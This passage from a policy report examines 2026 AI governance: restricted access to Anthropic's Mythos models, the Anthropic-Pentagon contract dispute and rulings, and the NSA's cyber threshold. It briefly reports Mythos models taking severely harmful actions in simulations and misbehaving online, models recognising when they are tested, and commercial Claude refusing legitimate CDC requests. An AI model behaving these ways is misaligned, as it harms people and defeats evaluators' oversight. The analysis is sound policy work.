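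The EU is further behind. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after the model's release and following months of talks. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that ENISA still did not have Mythos 5.1. The EU's legal powers may be little help with Mythos 5.1, because the AI Act covers models put on the European market and Anthropic had reserved this one for American organisations.

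| Anthropic model | Who could use it | UK AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more invited in June | Tested it in April | Still negotiating in May |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Glasswing partners for three days, then more than 100 US institutions from 26 June | Tested it by August | ENISA began testing in September |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Selected US organisations at launch | No access before release | No access in September |

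Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access to its models, including Mythos 5.1. Glasswing members are moving to a level called Specialized Access. Applying is fairer than waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

### The developer's control and Washington's override

No ally can get a restricted model without the developer's consent. UK AISI relies on developers to grant access voluntarily, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that changing this would take new legislation. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute which relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". That is a little harsh, since UK AISI has found many weaknesses in the models that companies did volunteer. But he is right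 that the institute had no way to object when Anthropic left it out.

The events of June are strong evidence for a separate claim, that the home government can override the developer's decisions. It is better at blocking access than compelling it, because export controls can stop a company from supplying a model but can't make it supply one to a tester. Washington got round this by lifting the controls in return for promises of cooperation. In September it seems to have needed only a request.

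The override has limits even for the United States. It applies to American companies, but anyone can download the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 without Washington's permission. It also takes effect late. Chatham House argues that restrictions imposed just before a release don't slow work on the next model, and the June directive left Anthropic's American staff free to keep developing theirs. Blocking a model also doesn't show whether its developer had rated it correctly. The government could remove Fable 5 from the market within hours, but it left the public unable to judge whether Amazon's discovery was serious enough to justify the removal.

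In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts. It complained that this order met none of those conditions.

Allied governments' one remaining source of influence is persuasion in Washington. It worked for Britain in October but may not keep working. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of testers with early access to American models could therefore look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious".

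### Does restricted release protect people?

The argument for restricted release is that a few months' head start with a powerful model lets defenders fix flaws before attackers can use it to exploit them. An attacker only needs to find a flaw and exploit it, while a defender has to find it, confirm it, tell the software's maintainers, wait for them to write a patch and then get users to install it. If everyone receives the model on the same day, attackers could exploit flaws before defenders finish these steps.

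Glasswing's early results support this. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers patched both before Anthropic described them. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

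But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching are now the bottleneck. Defenders' head start may also be short. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Kimi K3's one success on The Last Ones came in July, three and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Holding a model back after rivals have caught up adds little security and still keeps most defenders from using the model.

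Most defenders were left out. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced tools, but by June about 200, or at most about one in a thousand, had access or an invitation. The rest still benefit when partners fix shared software, because a patch to the Linux kernel protects everyone who installs it. But no Glasswing partner will search a hospital or water company's own unusual systems. Patches can also make organisations that are slow to install them less safe for a while, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

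The choice of partners also invites suspicion of favouritism. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, so its competitors could reasonably ask why it got to search its systems first. Anthropic can defend the June expansion by pointing to its estimate that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. But it made that estimate itself, and a company that disagreed had nobody to appeal to. The government's list had a similar problem, as Lutnick could change it whenever he liked. Washington had also worried about a partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie used the Mythos case to argue that Britain should pass the binding rules for leading developers that Labour promised in 2024. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body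 might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing.

Restricted release also makes a developer's claims harder to check. Anthropic couldn't describe unpatched flaws without helping attackers, so in April it published a cryptographic hash for many of them. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and any change to the document changes the code. When Anthropic publishes the description of a flaw, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written that description by April. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the flaw exists or is serious.

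No such device works for claims about how a model behaves. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. UK AISI had caught Mythos 5 misbehaving on the open internet and was well placed to check whether Mythos 5.1 was better, but it didn't have the model at launch.

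## Does military use of AI strengthen developers or governments?

The US government buys AI from the companies whose safety claims it wants to check. A developer can refuse to sell to the armed forces, and the government can buy from a rival or use the law to penalize the refusal. All three happened in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon now has more power than developers over the terms of military contracts, although the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the same department, reportedly kept using an Anthropic model after the ban. The government has learned little from this about whether developers set their capability thresholds correctly.

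### Bargaining power and fallback options

Economists explain bargaining power through each side's fallback, meaning what it would have without a deal. In the simplest model, each side gets its fallback plus a share of the gain from dealing. The gain is the deal's value minus both fallbacks.

Suppose a contract to supply an army with an AI model is worth 100 to the government and the developer together, counting both money and favourable terms. Without the contract, the government could use older software worth 20 to it, and the developer could earn 40 from other customers. The contract therefore adds 100 − 20 − 40 = 40. If they split this gain equally, the government gets 20 + 20 = 40 and the developer gets 40 + 20 = 60.

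If a second company offers a model almost as good, the government's fallback rises to 50. The gain from a deal with the developer shrinks to 10, so the government gets 55 and the developer 45. The government is 15 better off even though it bought nothing from the second company.

With an equal split, the government gets 50 + (*g* − *d*)/2, where *g* is its own fallback and *d* is the developer's. Lowering the developer's fallback therefore helps the government as much as raising its own by the same amount. A penalty that cut the developer's fallback from 40 to 10 would also give the government 55.

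| Situation | Government's fallback | Developer's fallback | Government gets | Developer gets | Each side's loss if the deal ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| A second supplier appears | 50 | 40 | 55 | 45 | 5 |
| One supplier, and the government threatens a penalty | 20 | 10 | 55 | 45 | 35 |
| A second supplier and a penalty | 50 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 20 |

The model assumes that legal coercion has no downside for the government, but courts can overturn a penalty, and the penalty may scare off other suppliers. It also ignores reputation. A company that gives way to one customer may lose the trust of its staff, and a government that gives way to one supplier can expect the others to ask for the same. The model assumes that the two sides can divide whatever they are arguing about, which is easier with a price than with a ban on autonomous weapons. And it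 assumes that both sides know what the product is worth, but a government that can't test a rival's AI model can't be sure how good its fallback is.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The fullest public account of how their relationship with Anthropic broke down is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Defense Department used special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic let military users do things it forbade to the public, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

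That prohibition existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. This reversed the usual information asymmetry, because the developer had to take the government's word about conduct the developer couldn't observe.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes the demand as use of Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language.

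At that meeting, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of sensitive government systems. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

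Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater".

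### Four rulings under two laws

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in San Francisco | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's ban |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Declined to suspend the designation during the case |
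| 27 August | Federal district court in San Francisco | Section 3252 | Struck down the designation |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | 2018 act | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The two courts treated the early requests very differently. In April, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against the prospect of a court managing how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during an active war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

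In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, warned that Anthropic might use back doors to disable Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, neither side disputed that Anthropic could not reach or change a model once the department had installed it. Lin also held that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond.

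The D.C. Circuit was applying a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the 2018 act to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work when needed. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the act was aimed at deception and subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

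Both rulings can stand because the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but they conflict on free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's criticism had motivated the government, while the D.C. Circuit majority held that the department excluded the company because it refused a contract term.

In early September, between the two rulings, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and its contractors. The designation under the 2018 act was still in force, and only the D.C. Circuit could review it, although the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* presents the post as contradicting Lin's ruling.

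The appeals are unfinished. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the last update to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The three reversals are suggestive, but they don't show how often the full court let such rulings stand. In California, the government appealed against the March injunction, and Axios expected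 it to contest the August ruling as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

### How well the bargaining model fits

The model accounts for the Pentagon's confidence in February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. By June, Michael was saying that the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete and that OpenAI and Google Gemini models were going onto classified networks with little disruption, MeriTalk reported. He had an interest in making the move sound easy. The six-month phase-out suggests that the department couldn't stop using Claude immediately, and Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep providing its services in the meantime.

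The designations also make sense as a way to leave Anthropic worse off without a deal. The company's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, and without it Anthropic would still have had all its other customers. But many of those customers also sell to the military, and Hegseth's announcement would have made them choose between the military and Anthropic. Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

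Michael's conduct fits this reading. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." Officials do not usually negotiate supply contracts with a company they believe will sabotage their weapons. Lin counted the email against the government.

In the model's terms, the judges have been deciding how far a government may lower a developer's fallback. Both sides agree that the Pentagon can stop buying from Anthropic. Judge Lin ruled that it cannot order military contractors to cut every tie with the company. The D.C. Circuit let the department keep Claude out of its own systems, including the parts that contractors build.

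The model wrongly predicts a deal. Both sides stood to gain from one and had agreed on almost everything else, but the talks collapsed. Anthropic argued in court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", so it was unlikely to give them up whatever the Pentagon offered. Amodei had also published an essay in January calling for a hard line against AI abuses in democracies, and he would have found it awkward to abandon that position a month later. The Pentagon also had a precedent to protect, because it was imposing the same clause on every supplier.

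Competition among suppliers strengthens governments only up to a point, because a developer that accepts every government demand may have trouble with the researchers it needs to build its next model. OpenAI and Google took over the military work, but some of their employees filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic.

### Who should limit military use?

Anthropic defended its limit on weapons with the factual claim that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human control, given the consequences of a mistake. It defended its limit on surveillance by arguing that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans, so a use could be lawful and still be harmful. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it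 found the limits unacceptable.

The government's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and the president can dismiss a defence secretary, but nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". As an example of what worried him, Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit's account mentions media reports that the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

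A commander who has to telephone a software company during an operation has a real problem, but there is little evidence that Anthropic wanted such a role. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest it beyond the two limits themselves, and no one disputed that Amodei had told the department he did not object to how it used Claude in that operation.

The disagreement is also narrower than the rhetoric on either side suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Anthropic accepts that the government may go elsewhere. They disagree about whether a company may sell to the military on conditions. A condition agreed in advance gives the company little veto power, because the department can read it before signing. It acts more like a veto if the department later depends on the product and can't replace it in time.

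"Lawful" doesn't settle the matter either, because in secret programmes the executive itself usually interprets the law. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former national security officials look to Congress. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that Congress should write the limits into law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, adds that a system of human accountability works only if the people running it respect checks and balances. Congress is the better place to decide about surveillance because that is a question of rights. Anthropic's claim about weapons is different because testers could measure how often Claude picks the wrong target.

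### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026, while both lawsuits were under way, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and set the rules for how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said there was "absolutely no question" that the new memorandum came from the Anthropic dispute.

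Four of its provisions affect bargaining power:

- Agencies must change their purchasing rules so that they can quickly take on the most advanced models from several vendors.
- Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of a system the armed forces depend on, disable it, degrade it or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. This covers subcontractors too.
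- The heads of agencies may grant exceptions of up to one year where national security requires it, and must report each one to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

Using several vendors gives the government a better fallback, as in the invented example. The rule against disabling a system addresses a weakness that appears only after the deal, when an army has built its plans around a model and the supplier could demand better terms. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down an installed model, so Claude Gov already met much of this rule. The words "prevent use of" could still apply to Anthropic if officials decide that a contractual ban on certain uses counts as preventing use. Breaking Defense interprets the termination rule as covering any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI.

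The policy's effect on suppliers depends on contracts that officials still have to write. In a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the policy into contract requirements. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that she was waiting to see what the termination power "looks like in a clause". She regards the memorandum as preparation for the next dispute. Shanahan thought it might also help with the current one, because if the government lost in court, it could cite the new policy and try again to cancel Anthropic's contracts. Tillipman thought that was unlikely to work.

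By allowing exceptions, the government concedes that it has no good fallback for some models. The exceptions also make the threat of termination less credible, since a supplier that knows it is irreplaceable can expect a waiver. A waiver gives an agency up to a year to look for a substitute, but the memorandum does not forbid a second waiver.

### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos was the obvious candidate for a waiver. Lin's order cites news reports that the agency began deploying the model in April, weeks after the president told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Her March injunction had already blocked that ban. Seven weeks after Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it", Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on the model.

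About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the NSA (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). Other agencies wanted the model too. In June, officials were clamouring for new AI tools, but the White House had not said whether they could use them (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*).

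This is good evidence that the government depended on Anthropic for one kind of work, since the NSA had strong political reasons to use something else and its own department had labelled Anthropic a security risk. But the dependence had limits. On 24 June DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that the White House had cut off some of the agency's users, so officials were willing to accept at least some of the disadvantages of losing the model. The dependence may also have been brief, because by Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI was only a few months behind.

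A developer's bargaining power over the military seems to last about as long as its technical lead. In February, when Anthropic was one of several companies with a capable general model, the Pentagon was ready to replace it. The White House resumed talks with the company in April, when it had a hacking model that nobody could match.

The government's dependence on Anthropic also damaged its case in California. Lin wrote that the discussions about Mythos were inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software. A government that wants to punish a supplier and keep its best product has to explain to a judge how it can consider the company dangerous and still need its help.

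### Could the Pentagon check Claude for itself?

In the litigation, the government also argued that it could not verify AI models. At a hearing in July, Justice Department lawyers called the models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon couldn't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, Michigan Public reports. Two of the three appeal judges were sympathetic. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

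According to Lin, the department and the cloud companies that host Claude already tested the security of each new model and evaluated it before the department approved it for use. They gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks, then compared its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. Lin noted that nothing in the government's record explained why the tests would miss a hidden bias or a gradual change in behaviour.

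The government's lawyers had a fair technical point, since tests can miss rare failures and models can recognise when they are being tested. But this is true of every frontier model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. The argument is therefore a reason for caution about using any of these models in weapons, but not for excluding Anthropic and buying from OpenAI. It also seems inconsistent with the demand that started the dispute, because the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, including autonomous weapons, even though it said it couldn't properly evaluate the model.

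The D.C. Circuit answered that a supplier's attitude matters because tests are incomplete. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the department can't go on using an old model "trapped in amber". If inspectors can't be sure what is inside the next version, they have to rely partly on trust. This argument has some merit, but it gives a government that has never learned to test models well wide discretion over which companies to distrust. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk.

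### How buying a model affects testing it

The limits Anthropic defended restrict what a particular customer may do with a model, whereas a capability threshold is based on what the model can do, whoever has it. Claude could be below every threshold in Anthropic's safety framework and still be too unreliable to choose targets. The NSA may want a model precisely because it is above the threshold for hacking. Even if the Pentagon wins the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose, it will still not know whether Anthropic has rated the model's dangers correctly.

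Military use affects thresholds indirectly, through the incentives of the people who check them. In the invented example, a government with a second supplier would lose only 5 if it found its first supplier's model unsafe and stopped using it. A government that had obtained the same terms by threatening its only supplier would lose 35, so it has much more reason to hope that the tests come out well. The Anthropic dispute doesn't show whether officials behave this way, because the Pentagon dropped Claude over contract terms, not a test result. It does suggest that the memorandum's preference for several suppliers is good for honest testing as well as for prices.

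There is better evidence that a military buyer presses for looser limits. Claude Gov can refuse less and monitor less than the public version. It records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. In its September ruling, the D.C. Circuit took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Such fears have some basis, since in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners found a solution. Soldiers and disease investigators have legitimate uses for answers that a developer should keep from the public.

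But the same government also needs strong safeguards. The Pentagon punished Anthropic in March for limiting its customers too much, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market because its safeguards seemed too weak. The two departments were thinking of different users, so neither was necessarily wrong, but a developer could reasonably be unsure which of them would judge its next model.

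Procurement can help verification too. CAISI has to ask developers for access, whereas a department about to spend $200 million can refuse to sign until it has tested the product. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects. Memorandum 11 extends this approach by requiring the NSA's director and other officials to produce standard methods for testing AI in national security work. It also calls for a dedicated test range if Congress provides the money, and it allows exceptions for testing, so an agency could keep examining models from a company it has otherwise stopped buying from.

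Nguyen sees this as a shift from voluntary testing through a civilian standards body to testing that a contract requires. A contract could demand the evidence hardest to get by asking, such as full transcripts, scores at several computing budgets and notice of new internal models. The D.C. Circuit's ruling would probably strengthen such a demand, because it lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that refuses a term the department considers essential. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Hegseth used that pressure to remove limits, and a secretary who cared about safety evidence could use it to obtain that evidence.

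Memorandum 11's testing rules apply only to systems that agencies adopt, and they cover whether a system is secure, reliable and under its commander's control. A model could pass all of these tests and still be able to help a terrorist make a pathogen. The tests also cover the version that the military buys, while the public uses another with different safeguards. The rules don't cover companies that don't sell to the military.

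The Pentagon may also lack the people to do this testing well. According to Bot Mutiny, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had filled only three of its ten posts for responsible AI by February 2026. The department's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

The public also may not learn what military testers find. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reports that the Pentagon's main AI office became the Super Intelligence Office this autumn and removed most of its leadership list from its website. Spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven, the department's main AI system for command and intelligence. If the testers answer to the officials who want to use a model, and only those officials see the results, outsiders can't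 tell whether dependence on the model influenced the testers' judgement. The NSA is in an especially awkward position because it has used Mythos in its own operations, helps write the military's testing methods and helps decide which models the government treats as dangerous.

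## Can the US government set and apply a threshold of its own?

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the NSA's director determines how good at hacking a model must be before the government asks to see it early. The government can therefore set its own threshold, at least for cyber capability. Applying it is harder because developers don't have to submit their models.

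### From benchmark to trusted partners

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the rules on thresholds. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to do two jobs in consultation with White House officials and NIST. It does not mention CAISI.

One job was to build a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and Defense Department officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

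The other job was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is above the threshold
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure

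Section 3 ends with a disclaimer. Nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

This wording gives developers a lot of discretion. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could comply by giving two days of access. The period comes before release to selected partners, although Breaking Defense (2026) described it as 30 days before publication. It therefore wouldn't apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The order also doesn't specify which version the government should receive, and a model with its safeguards on may refuse the tasks the NSA wants to measure.

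A month is long enough to run a test that already exists. GPT-6 Astra's runs on UK AISI's hardest simulated network typically took less than two days, and testers can do many runs at once. But that network took five months to build, so the NSA will need its tests ready before a model arrives. If a new model solves all of them, a month won't be long enough to build harder ones.

The White House may have considered a longer period, but the evidence is weak. Your AI Reference (2026), a small news site, reported that a draft from May had a 90-day window and that officials dropped it over concerns about competition with China. Lawfare found the signed order nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both accounts can be right if the 90-day window came from an earlier draft or was one of the few differences.

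The biggest difference from a company's safety framework is that crossing the government's threshold triggers no required safeguards. OpenAI's policy requires particular safeguards before the release of a model it rates High for cybersecurity, but section 3 requires none when the NSA designates a model as covered. The designation only identifies for the developer which models the government would like to see first and whose early users it would like to help choose.

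### How voluntary is it?

A developer can leave this process at any point by declining to ask about a model, refusing access to one that the NSA considers covered, or ignoring the government's views on partners. The order gives the NSA no power to obtain a model before it is released, when a test could still affect the release. Breaking Defense wrote that there is no opting out of the NSA's oversight because the order directs the agency to run the benchmarking in any case, but this is true only of models the NSA can obtain for itself, such as those already on public sale.

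The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. It also noted that the order provided no new money. The order also gave the Treasury the task of setting up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, but the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it.

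In practice, refusing the government became risky within two weeks, when the Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The department then decided which organisations could use Mythos 5. This looked very much like licensing, but it didn't breach the order, because the disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorises and section 5 preserves every agency's existing powers.

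The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance. A developer may submit a model early to avoid being surprised by an export control directive, or it may withhold it because the government could use what it learns to block a release.

The evidence so far suggests that the largest developers cooperate. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on 26 June, five weeks before the framework was due. In September a senior US official said the policy for every new frontier model had been to secure American systems before sharing the model with partners, which implies that agencies were getting the models. But a company that cooperates because it fears a different law can't tell what would satisfy the government, which the threshold was supposed to make clear.

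### Less information after June

The same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter dated 30 June to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the two White House officials with influence over the centre. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) includes the letter. Budd agreed with the administration's aim of securing critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. He argued that published findings help other researchers and the companies themselves, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked for publication "to the extent possible".

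The following month, CAISI published its reports on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, addressing Budd's concern about competition with China. It isn't clear whether the letter influenced their publication.

Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share test results with developers and researchers. The text is ambiguous because one sentence directs officials to determine the threshold and to share assessments "as appropriate", and the next gives "such a determination" to the director. That phrase more naturally refers to the threshold. If Budd is right, though, the same official sets the threshold and decides who learns how a model scored against it.

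The voluntary framework has been no more open. The White House finalised it in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished, so a smaller developer, or a hospital that might want to become a trusted partner, could not look up the terms.

The NSA reportedly wants access to all models. There is a good technical reason for this, since nobody can confirm that a model is below the threshold without testing it. Under the order, the government examines an unreleased model only if the developer asks, and a company that underestimates its model may never ask. Routine access would help the government find these models, which are the ones it most needs to find.

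Developers have reasons to resist. The NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it may want a model for its own operations. The Congressional Research Service also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a target for attackers. The order promises to protect confidentiality and intellectual property and to limit use, but it leaves the details to the unpublished framework.

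### What changed in the autumn

The administration made three announcements about AI within a week of each other. None of them altered the NSA's threshold.

On 29 September Trump signed an order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Kratsios had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the statutory one. Existing rules and contracts are exempt. *AI by any other name?*, an analysis by the lawyer Dickey, likewise found that the order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now.

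The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the same day, has more to do with safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways
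- an internal team that checks those controls and makes sure problems get fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else

The internal checks would fill a gap, since most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit. The outside auditors could also be useful, but The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they will assess whether systems work as their designers intended. Because this makes the company's own intention the standard, an auditor could confirm that a developer followed its safety framework exactly and have no reason to ask whether the thresholds in it were too high. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord's four layers include no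 report to the government or the public.

The accord is also voluntary and creates no new requirements, though it says that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, was not among the six.

Trump also said then that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that the president had not said what powers the force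 would have or outlined any oversight.

The Force began work in mid-October. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its 120-day period runs into February 2027.

| Measure in 2026 | Testing | Threshold | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (2 June) | Classified tests of hacking ability, on models that developers submit or the government can obtain | Determined by the NSA's director | Assessments go to developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
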